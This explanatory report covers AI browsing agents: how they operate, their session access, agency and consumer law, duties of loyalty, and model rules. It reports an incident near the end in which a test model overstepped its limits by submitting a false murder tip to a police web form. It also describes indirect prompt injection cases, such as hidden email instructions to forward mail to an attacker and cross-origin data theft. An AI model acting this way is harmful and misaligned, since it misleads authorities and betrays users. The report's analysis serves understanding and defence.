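# A job description for AI browsing agents: duties, permissions and supervision

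## What is an AI browsing agent, and why does it need a job description?

An AI browsing agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out tasks for a user. It reads pages, clicks buttons, types into fields and submits forms, often on sites where the user has already signed in. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer such agents to consumers for tasks like comparing hotel prices, ordering groceries or filling in a long registration form. A job description for such an agent is a set of rules for what it should do, what it may see and change, when it must stop and ask, and who is responsible for the outcome.

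Suppose a traveller tells an AI browsing agent, "Book me a train to the conference for under €120, using my saved card." The request leaves out the city, the date, whether the traveller wants a return ticket and whether the €120 has to cover a seat reservation. A colleague would probably manage anyway. An agent fills those gaps by looking around in the traveller's browser, then buys a ticket with the saved card.

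### The working loop

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), a security study, defines a browser agent as a loop. Software around the AI model converts the current page into a form the model can process. The model returns one or more actions: go to an address, click, type, or finish. The software performs them in the browser, then repeats the cycle with the resulting page. The user states the task once, at the beginning.

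Agents read a page in one of two ways, visual or semantic, according to *Introduction to agents* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2025), a Google guide for web developers. A visual agent takes a snapshot of the page as a person would see it and uses an image-reading model to find the buttons and fields. A semantic agent reads the text and structure directly from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a visual agent. The model processed a screenshot, reasoned about it together with earlier screenshots and actions, and then clicked, scrolled or typed with a virtual mouse and keyboard. It repeated these steps until it judged the task complete or needed user input.

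For the train, the agent chooses each step of the loop as it goes. It might open the traveller's calendar, find the conference, go to a rail company's site, enter two stations and a date, and check the fares. If the only ticket under €120 is for a train that arrives after the opening session, the agent goes back and tries the evening before.

That separates the agent from a chatbot and from an ordinary automation script. Klepper and Kulikowski use a bookshop to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can recommend a book, while an agent can open the book's page, start the checkout and, if the book is out of stock, try another shop. Bad advice from a chatbot takes effect only if the user acts on it, whereas an agent can mistakenly buy a non-refundable ticket itself.

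A script repeats steps that a programmer wrote, such as opening an address, filling in a field and pressing a button. It breaks when the site moves the button, but anyone who reads its code can tell in advance what it will try to do. Browser autofill is a simpler tool of the same kind. Business Standard's *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India* draws the same contrast between entering stored details in a form and handling a whole series of actions. An agent can handle pages nobody planned for, but its behavior is harder to predict. In OpenAI's early trials, the agent found a suitable London concert hall in 8 of 10 attempts when the request spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 when it did neither. Those scores date from January 2025 and tell us little about current models, but they show a sensitivity to the wording of a request that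 scripts don't have.

### What a logged-in session hands over

When a person signs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to each later request. The site then treats whoever controls the browser as the account holder. An agent working in the same browser inherits this logged-in session, so every request it sends is, as Hossen puts it, authenticated as the user.

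A site has no other easy way to tell an agent from a person. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, includes an entry on *Browser Use*, a popular open-source tool whose traffic consists of the same clicks and form entries that a person would produce. The Index found no mechanism by which the tool identifies itself to sites, and the tool's maker advertises infrastructure that is "stealth by default". Other agents may identify themselves, but a session cookie alone does not show whether a person or an agent is using the site.

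The permissions requested at installation show how broad a browsing agent's access can be. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the documentation for one of the company's browser add-ons, Chrome may ask the user to let the add-on "Read and change all your data on all websites", see the browsing history from every signed-in device, and manage downloads and bookmarks. OpenAI adds narrower controls, such as asking the user before the agent uses each new site, but the underlying permissions are still close to total.

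Someone who lends a colleague a bank card to buy a ticket does not also give them access to their email, tax account and medical records. A user who lets an agent into their everyday browser may well hand over all of these together. The delegated authority, meaning the part of the user's own power to act that they intend to give the agent, is a small fraction of what the session technically gives it. An agent needs a written job description mainly because the browser does not restrict it to the task, so someone has to set the limits.

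One partial remedy is to give the agent its own browser. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* announces a version that shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps the agent away from the user's open tabs, cookies and passwords. This works well for pure research. Booking the train is harder, because a saved card is usually stored in an account. Once the traveller signs in to the rail site in the separate browser, the agent can again act as the account holder there, though it still can't reach the mailbox or the bank.

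### Origins, least privilege and prompt injection

Browsers do have one old and strong internal barrier, the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port, so a page fetched over encrypted HTTPS has a different origin from the same page fetched over plain HTTP. The policy stops a script running on one origin from reading data that belongs to another, which is why an advertiser's page in one tab cannot read the webmail in the next. It has never restricted people, who can copy whatever they like between tabs. An agent is software, but it can move data between tabs as a person does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that what an agent reads on one page stays in its interaction history, and the agent may later type it into a page of a different origin. This can happen without an attacker. If a page displays another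 site's content in a frame and the user asks for a summary in a text box, the framed content can end up in the box.

The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrates such a theft of data across origins on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. It reports that the preconditions also existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Applying the same-origin policy to agents may not be enough, because data can also be exposed within a single origin. *SPIDES* (2026), a proposal for controlling how information moves through browser agents, includes a test case in which a direct message on a social network instructs the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into the public profile on the same site. Many transfers between origins, meanwhile, are what the user wants. To book the train, for example, the agent has to take the conference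 date from the calendar to the rail site.

A more general principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its present task needs. To book the train, the agent would get permission to read one calendar entry, read and fill in pages on one rail site, and spend up to €120 on one card. These permissions would end when the ticket arrives. Current products partly follow this principle. In *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google promises to restrict its agent to sites and actions relevant to the task.

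The case for narrow access rests largely on indirect prompt injection, which is text in a page or message that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the primary new threat to all agentic browsers and says it can appear even in a user review. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the other emails to an attacker. Hossen uses an older term, "confused deputy", for an agent in this position. The agent uses the authority of the user's session on a target chosen by the page, and nothing checks whether that authority was meant for that target. In Anthropic's own tests, almost no attacks now get past its full set of defences, but the company still describes the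 problem as a moving target.

### Products, January 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI released Operator, the first of the well-known consumer agents, on 23 January 2025. It offered the agent to subscribers of its expensive Pro plan in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator worked in a remote browser and asked the user to take over for logins and payment details. That July, OpenAI integrated it into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent".

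Perplexity, an AI search company, instead built the agent into a browser for everyday use. AI Agent Index's *Comet* dates that browser to 9 July 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) records a broad desktop release in October and an Android version in November. Anthropic chose an extension for Google's Chrome. The extension began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users*, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes* record 10,000 by mid-September. In August 2026 Anthropic declared the extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, generally available on every paid plan.

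OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) then announced a complete browser on 21 October 2025. Its agent could act on sites where the user was logged in or, as a precaution, work in a logged-out mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported in July that the browser's functions would move into a new ChatGPT desktop app. Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed Atlas users to that app and to a Chrome extension.

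Google launched auto browse, the agent built into Chrome, in January 2026 for its two most expensive AI plans. It reached Android in May. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported that Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India on 3 December. A Google vice president said he had used it on a school lottery form more than ten pages long.

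OpenAI released a large upgrade to its Chrome extension on 15 October 2026. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Chat mode that reads the open tabs and a Work mode that can also operate them. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports about 7 million users, citing the extension's store page. The main consumer products in late 2026 compare as follows.

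| Product | Where it works | Whose logins it uses | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT extension | The user's Chrome, Edge, Brave or Opera | The user's existing ones | All ChatGPT plans, though Rijo found it unclear whether all include tab control |
| ChatGPT desktop app | A built-in browser or a cloud browser | Those the user sets up there | Depends on plan and region |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's Chrome on a computer | The user's existing ones | Every paid Claude plan |
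| Claude Cowork browser | A browser inside the desktop app | None from the user's browser, unless the user shares them | Users of the Cowork desktop app |
| Chrome auto browse | The user's Chrome, on a computer or Android | The user's existing ones | Google AI Pro and Ultra; AI Plus in the US and India |
| Perplexity Comet | Its own browser | Those the user has in Comet | Computer and mobile users |

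Unlike Operator, most of these products work in the browser where the user's accounts already are. Supervision has also loosened. Operator was supposed to ask before any significant action, but Claude in Chrome can now act without approval for each step if a second AI system finds that the step is safe and matches the request.

### What the job description has to settle

The train booking raises a question under each of the six matters that a job description has to cover:

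- Whom the agent serves. The traveller is the principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, but the provider wrote its standing rules and the rail company would like to sell a dearer fare.
- Its tasks. Does booking the train include picking a seat, or joining a loyalty scheme that brings the price under €120?
- Its access. It needs the conference date, and it may have the whole mailbox in which to look for it.
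- Approvals. The traveller mentioned the card, which may or may not mean "pay without asking me".
- Supervision. Someone has to be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it, even if the traveller has gone to lunch.
- Accountability. If the ticket is for the wrong Thursday, somebody bears the cost.

Providers, users and browser engineers have already written parts of the answers, in five places. The most basic is the set of rules that the provider gives the model through training or standing instructions. OpenAI trained its Computer-Using Agent to ask before submitting an order or sending an email, and to decline banking transactions. Such training makes a behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it.

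The second place is product policy, the terms and help pages where a company explains what its agent will do and who carries the risk. Google words this carefully, saying that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, and that it "aims to ask" for confirmation before submitting a form. On the same page, Google plainly makes the user responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases.

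Users set some of the rules in the settings. OpenAI's extension lets them allow a site for one chat, always allow it, or refuse it. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes modes ranging from manual approval to "Skip all approvals", in which the agent never pauses and no automatic check runs.

The task request comes next, and it is the only part specific to the current errand. A good one amounts to a mandate that states the goal, the limits, the spending cap, the permitted sites and the point at which the task ends. One of OpenAI's sample prompts, which Rijo reproduces, in effect sets an approval rule by asking the agent to fill out a registration form and "stop before submitting".

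The last place is browser code, ordinary software whose fixed rules apply regardless of what the model concludes. When a user lets Gemini sign in to a site, Google's password manager does it without showing the model the password. Code also gives the agent abilities. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude needs a single Chrome permission, "debugger", to click, type and take screenshots.

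The five layers sometimes conflict and leave gaps. The traveller's request seems to authorise payment with the saved card, while Google's policy may require the traveller to complete the payment. An "always allow" that the traveller clicked for the rail site last spring would still apply, though it was meant for an earlier trip. The €120 limit appears only in the task request. Google's help page lists no spending cap among the settings for auto browse, so the limit holds only if the model still applies it on the payment page, where the seat reservation has taken the total to €124.

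## Whom does the agent work for, and who answers for its mistakes?

When the seat reservation raises the ticket price to €124, the traveller would want the agent to stop, and the rail company would like it to pay. Web standards called browsers "user agents" long before AI agents existed, and the term implies that the user's wishes come first. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops many of those standards, defined a user agent in a privacy document as a program that acts on a user's behalf (W3C, 1998).

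### The duties of a user agent

W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025) gives such a program four duties towards its user:

- Protection goes beyond ordinary security such as encryption. The user agent also has to limit how long it keeps data, help ensure that sites collect only what is strictly necessary, and require guarantees from anyone it can reasonably know will receive the data.
- Discretion concerns what it passes on. It may share personal data if it takes care over how. A browsing agent would be discreet if it gave the rail company the traveller's name and kept quiet about the medical appointment it saw in the calendar.
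- Honesty means telling the user what is relevant to them, in a form they can understand and at a time when they can attend to it. A paragraph deep in the terms of service doesn't count.
- Loyalty puts the user's interest ahead of everyone else's, including that of the company that made the software. If the software acts against the user and its maker benefits, W3C calls this "self-dealing". It remains disloyal even when the same action also does something useful for the user.

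Software can be loyal in this sense and still resist some of what its user asks. A browser, for instance, makes it hard to open a site whose identity it can't verify, because the user presumably wants to avoid impostors.

Robin Berjon, one of the document's two editors, had already argued for such duties in a paper, *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents*. A fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of their own. Pluralistic's *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"*, an essay on the paper, gives the example of a lawyer who thinks a client should settle and must say so, even if a longer case would bring in more fees. Berjon would extend this duty to the software people use to access the web, and considers backing it with law, partly because European privacy law has been so poorly enforced.

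Pluralistic also separates "clumsy" user agents, which fail their users because of a fault, from "faithless" ones, which fail them because their makers designed them to serve somebody else. A browsing agent is clumsy if it misreads a conference date and faithless if it picks the rail company that pays its provider the highest commission. The traveller might lose €40 either way, but better engineering would help only with the misread date.

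In August 2026 W3C's technical architecture group applied these ideas directly to AI. Its *Web User Agents* (2026) counts generative AI systems as user agents when they help people navigate websites or perform automated actions for them. It lists the duties of protection, honesty and loyalty, and protection now includes handling data carefully. A user agent that acts automatically has to make clear what it is doing and what will follow. Its maker may charge for the service if the payment is fair and the user agreed to it in advance. These conditions would easily allow a monthly subscription but not a commission that the user never heard about.

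These are industry norms, with no penalty for breaking them. W3C's members endorsed the privacy principles, but the consortium has not endorsed the August text, which is a draft.

### What the law would expect of a human agent

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often rely on, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal, the person they act for, wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal because of something the principal said or did.

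If the traveller had sent a human assistant to buy the ticket with the same €120 limit, the assistant would have no actual authority to pay €124. But if the traveller had let this assistant book trains on their account for years, and nobody had told the rail company about the limit, the company could reasonably assume that the assistant was allowed to pay €124 and could hold the traveller to the purchase. A principal can also become bound by approving an unauthorised deal afterwards, which is called ratification. Knowingly travelling on the €124 ticket would probably count as ratification.

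The assistant owes the traveller duties of loyalty, care and obedience. They may not take a secret commission from the rail company, and they must book with ordinary competence, follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority. An assistant who breaks these duties may have to compensate the traveller for the loss. If apparent authority leaves the traveller with a ticket they never approved, they can therefore claim against the assistant.

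From a website's side, a browsing agent in a logged-in session looks like a very strong case of apparent authority. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that the site therefore has no way to refuse a request that goes beyond what the user delegated. In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a signed digital credential that shows the site who the user is, that an AI agent is acting for them, and what the agent may do. In their example of a flight purchase, a booking service stores the card and enforces an explicit spending limit, so the limit no longer depends on an AI model following its prompt. Such a credential would also matter legally, because a rail company that could read the €120 cap would struggle to claim it reasonably believed the agent was authorized to spend €124.

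The analogy with a human delegate holds fairly well for entitlements. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a delegate needs no new entitlement of its own, because it exercises one that the principal already holds. Whether websites must accept this is a separate dispute.

The analogy does not extend to the duties, because software is not a legal person and can't owe anyone loyalty or care. It also has no money to pay compensation. The law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to hold under existing common law that the provider owes the duties instead, since an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. A ChatGPT or Claude subscriber does not direct OpenAI or Anthropic in that way. ZwillGen, a law firm, likewise sees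 no inherent fiduciary relationship between an AI developer and the people who use its product.

This is a substantial gap. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that fiduciary duties and accountability let people trust a human agent they can't watch closely. Someone who lets a browsing agent shop during lunch is watching just as little, and may assume from the word "agent" that somebody owes them loyalty.

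### The law that treats the agent as a tool

American law on electronic transactions binds the user more simply. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. This definition is broad enough to cover a browsing agent, though the drafters were thinking of an online bookshop's ordering system or a carmaker's computer that reorders parts.

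Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it resulted from that person's act, and the official comment counts acts of the person's electronic agent as the person's own. The National Conference of Commissioners reasons that an electronic agent, like any other tool, has no will of its own, so the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The intention that a contract normally requires comes from how people program and use the machine.

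Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Its definition of an electronic agent, reproduced by the online law library OpenJurist, is almost identical. Under the Act, a contract doesn't lose its validity merely because an electronic agent helped to form it. But as the technology company TinyFish notes in *The Load-Bearing Word*, its essay on the statute, the agent's action must be "legally attributable" to the person whom the contract would bind. Neither statute fully defines when an action is attributable. Both remove the objection that no human was involved, and leave most other questions to ordinary contract law.

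The tool theory suits the carmaker's computer better than it suits a browsing agent, because the carmaker chose the stock level at which the computer places an order, while the traveller programmed nothing and the agent chose the train. UETA's drafters assumed in their comment that a program works within preset limits, but they thought that programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" might appear within the Act's useful life. They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

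Such a reinterpretation would less clearly help the traveller. If a court treated the software more like a human agent, the rail company could fall back on apparent authority. The traveller would still have nobody to sue for breach of duty unless the court also found that the provider owed them a duty.

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that system offered no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Commentators disagree about how far this right reaches. The obvious case is someone who types 10 tickets instead of 1 on a site that charges the card immediately. The buyer has to report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from what they received. A seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

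The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a post on the risks of agent purchases, reads the section as letting people avoid transactions that their own AI agents entered into without an opportunity to correct errors. That reading seems too generous. According to the official comment, the right covers only errors by individuals. An error by an electronic agent counts as a system error, and the general law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching it. The traveller could perhaps argue that the vague request was itself a human error. But most ticket sites provide the opportunity to correct by displaying the date and price for review before payment, and the agent would have clicked past that page.

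Virginia has a more flexible rule. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, a court may grant appropriate relief when a deal between electronic agents results from fraud or "electronic mistake". The statute wouldn't help the traveller, because it covers transactions in software and information, not train tickets.

### Whose instructions come first

An agent also needs an order of precedence for the instructions it receives from people and texts. Its provider sets this order in general rules for the model.

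OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should prefer the higher level when two conflict. A small set of hard rules at the top binds everyone. Below them are defaults that users can change, so a user can get a rude joke about themselves if they ask for one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a 2025 post on the blog thezvi, summarises the order, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The platform is OpenAI, and a developer is a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's model. Web pages are untrusted text, so instructions on them have no authority unless someone higher up has told the agent to follow them.

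OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to its announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the Spec was reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement mentions new guidance on judgement in unfamiliar situations and on side effects, but no new order of authority.

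Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, names three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should trust them in roughly that order, with exceptions. An operator may restrict what Claude does for a user, for example by confining it to train bookings, but may not turn it against that user's basic interests. Claude should treat text in search results, documents and web pages, including any instructions in it, as information to weigh.

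The two companies broadly agree on whose instructions take priority, and both say an agent should not take orders from a web page. Their agreement does not establish how reliably a model follows that rule under attack. Anthropic lets a business customer limit the service but not use it against the person it serves, and a duty of loyalty would set the same limit.

In agency law, a principal is the person whose interests the agent serves. Anthropic's constitution uses the word more broadly, for anyone whose instructions count. A provider can rank its own rules above the user's wishes without being disloyal, just as a human travel agent has to follow rules that the customer can't waive, such as a ban on booking under a false name. But a company could use the same rank to protect its revenue. With a consumer browsing agent, one company often trains the model, builds the product and sells the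 subscription, so no independent business customer stands between the provider and the user. If a retailer builds a shopping agent on another company's model, the retailer's instructions outrank the shopper's.

### Divided loyalty

A browsing agent can have conflicts of interest like those of a human broker. Its provider might earn a referral fee from one hotel chain, sell advertising to another, or own a shop that competes with other sellers. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), an article on personal AI, warns of "double agents" that claim to represent their user while secretly working for others.

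Amazon illustrates how such a conflict could arise. A brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues describes its "Buy for Me" agent, launched in April 2025, which buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon combined this with a shopper's purchase history, preferences and audio data in "Alexa for Shopping". The service may well save people time, but Amazon also gains data on purchases from its competitors and has reasons to favour its own goods and advertisers. It does not tell users how the agent weighs these interests. The brief does not show that Amazon has steered customers, only that it has an incentive to.

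Steering is harder to notice with an agent than with an ordinary search page. Someone searching for hotels sees a list and can scroll past the advertisements, which are usually labelled, while someone who delegates the search may see only one booking. If the agent chose a €140 hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission, the traveller has no reason to suspect that a better one cost €110.

Experiments show that shopping agents can choose badly even when nobody has paid to influence them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online marketplace and let agents running on several leading models shop there. They randomised the products' position, price, rating, reviews and labels to isolate the effect of each. All the models favoured products in the top row, but they differed in which column they favoured. They tended to avoid products tagged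 "sponsored" and to prefer those with the platform's endorsement. Lower prices and better ratings made products more likely to be chosen, as they do with people, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models. When a seller's AI made small changes to product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, the seller sometimes gained substantial market share.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

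Both studies used models from 2025, and the specific biases have probably changed since. They tested for biases that outsiders can exploit, not for secret commissions. A marketplace that controls the layout and the badges could influence an agent without any deal with its provider. The agents' bias against "sponsored" tags is mildly encouraging for users, though it only helps them when the advertisement is labelled.

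Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies behind consumer agents. It would require them to disclose commercial relationships that could influence a choice, and to avoid steering that materially undermines the user's interests. The researchers think disclosure alone is insufficient because a user can't evaluate options that the agent never displayed. Companies could use data from a task only for that task unless the user gave informed consent to other uses, and they would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would cover only what the user delegated, and would start in sectors such as healthcare and finance.

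Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, takes a similar approach. It would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and would forbid agents to benefit their provider in ways that harm the user. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that users could not waive the draft's fiduciary-style duties. The act was still a discussion draft when the Stanford brief appeared in August.

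Similar proposals for social media and search companies attracted serious criticism. Tuch (2021) answers two of the main objections in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. The first is that company law requires directors to put shareholders before customers, and the second is that large technology firms may be too self-interested for loyalty to be practical. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the earlier idea never became law for a different reason. Fiduciary duties require a defined purpose, real delegation and a user made vulnerable by trust, and digital platforms lacked these.

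A browsing agent fits that description much better than a social network does, because the traveller has given it a specific errand and a card to pay with. The shareholder objection also looks weaker, since banks, brokers and law firms already combine profit with duties to clients. Enforcement is the harder problem. A user who overpays €30 for a hotel is unlikely to find out and even less likely to sue. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues want regulators involved as well.

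### One wrong ticket

Suppose the agent stays under the cap but gets the date wrong. It buys a non-refundable €118 ticket for the Thursday before the conference and charges it to the traveller's saved credit card. The traveller notices two days later. No attacker was involved and nobody took a commission.

The rail company is in a strong position because it received a proper order from a logged-in customer and supplied what the order specified. In the United States, the traveller would have to rely on the law of mistake. A court may release a party from a contract because that party alone was mistaken about a basic assumption, but generally only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. The mistaken party must also not have borne the risk of the mistake. An order for an ordinary Thursday ticket would give the seller no reason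 to suspect a mistake.

Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) is a leading judgment on mistakes by automated traders. Trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The Court of Appeal refused to undo the trades, and assessed knowledge of the mistake by looking at what the software's programmer knew. That software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The court's approach is difficult to apply to an AI model whose developer never considered the specific purchase it makes.

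The EU's Consumer Rights Directive often gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but this right excludes passenger transport. The directive does require ticket sellers to make the consumer explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, typically with a button that says so. Otherwise, the consumer is not bound by the purchase. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's click counts as the consumer's own acknowledgement. In the United States, federal rules require airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, if the flight is at least a week away.

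The provider made the software that got the date wrong, and a human travel agent who made that mistake would probably have to pay for it. But *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a study for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, found that AI companies generally don't agree to act as fiduciary agents in their consumer terms. They put the risk on users through "as is" disclaimers, user-responsibility clauses and caps on liability. Google's help page for auto browse, which warns about unexpected purchases, is typical.

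Such terms may not always be enforceable. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an American court could find a complete transfer of responsibility to the user unconscionable. A negligence claim might still fail, because US courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss between parties who have a contract. EU law on unfair terms is more helpful to consumers, since a clause that inappropriately excludes their rights when a service is defective may not bind them. EU rules on digital services also require the agent to be reasonably fit for its purpose. The standard remedies are a repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract, so the user might get back part of a month's subscription. Compensation for the €118 would depend on national law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers injury, damaged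 property and lost data but not purely financial loss.

The traveller's remaining option is the card issuer. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. The definition of "unauthorised" uses terms from agency law: the person using the card must have had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder must have received no benefit. The traveller told the agent to use the card, so this claim looks weak. A billing dispute over services "not delivered as agreed" also has little chance, because the rail company is ready to carry the traveller on the Thursday printed on the ticket.

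In the EU, a bank has to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. The customer and the bank agree on what form consent takes, and a limit the customer sets in a chat with an AI agent is not part of that agreement. For many online payments, the bank also asks the customer to approve the transaction, often in its app, and must show the amount and the payee. An attentive traveller would catch a charge of €124 at that point. The approval request does not normally show the travel date, so the €118 ticket for the wrong Thursday would look correct.

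## How far does an instruction reach?

The traveller's request for a train to the conference was only 14 words long. To carry it out, the agent has to find the date in the calendar, type the traveller's name into the passenger form and accept the rail company's conditions of carriage. These steps follow so plainly from the request that nobody would mention them. A human assistant would have what agency law calls implied authority to do whatever the errand ordinarily requires.

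Other steps are clearly out of bounds. Paying €150 would exceed the stated limit. The instruction doesn't mention falsely claiming a student discount, but few travellers would want an agent to lie to a rail company for them.

The steps the traveller never thought about are harder. The rail site opens with a cookie banner, and "Accept all" is the quickest way past it. Anyone who joins the loyalty scheme can get a €112 fare. The last cheap train leaves the evening before, so taking it means paying for a night in a hotel. The 14-word instruction neither allows nor forbids any of these steps. The agent can guess what the traveller would want, ask them, or give up, and someone has to decide in advance when it should do each.

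### What the companies' model rules require

In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI expects an agent with an incomplete instruction to fill in the details itself rather than ask about everything, while carefully controlling the real-world side effects of its actions.

The October 2025 version of the Spec distinguishes between misunderstanding a task and making a mistake while carrying it out (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant that deletes every file when the user asks it to clean up the desktop has misunderstood the task. To avoid this, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. To guard against mistakes in execution, the Spec recommends limiting side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds.

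An agent might book a train ticket for the wrong Thursday because it misunderstood the request or because it made a mistake while booking. If the user's calendar contains two conferences, the agent may have picked the wrong one, and a short question would have prevented that. But if it picked the right conference and then clicked the wrong date on the rail site, it would have had no reason to ask, and only checking the finished order against the request would catch the error.

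The 2025 Spec requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for tasks that are open-ended, spend resources or have significant side effects. The scope must define which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and how to control them, and when the model must pause for clarification or approval. It must also include a timer or another stopping point, after which the model may not continue unless someone renews the scope. The user doesn't always have to write the scope, because the product's design can also set it.

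The Spec tells the model to assume that people would much rather avoid side effects they didn't foresee. The model should prefer approaches that cause fewer of them, make its actions reversible where it can, and check with the user before doing something costly or permanent. The October 2026 revision may word this differently.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution has no comparable list of what a scope must contain. Under it, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It should behave like a conscientious professional, which includes staying within what its principals asked for and authorised. It should also avoid high-stakes actions that they have forbidden or would forbid if asked. The "would forbid" condition covers steps nobody considered, but it depends on Claude correctly predicting its user's answer.

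Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so the constitution says Claude should look for a way to ask its question while it continues with other work, or make its choices easy to see and undo. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. If something blocks the task, such as a refused permission, Claude should be especially wary of concluding that the rule doesn't apply or that the situation isn't real. Claude is allowed to report that it can't do the job as specified.

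OpenAI's approach sets more of the limits before the task begins, while Anthropic's leaves more to judgement during the task. Either approach might handle the hotel night sensibly. Two incidents from 2026 show how instructions can fail, one with an Anthropic model in a test and the other with a Meta product in ordinary use.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, thought up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page, on the Philadelphia police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips from the public.

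The model filled in the form and submitted it at 11:27 pm on 18 July. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the message, in which the model wrote of "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The message also asked the police to get in touch, although the model had left the optional name and contact fields blank.

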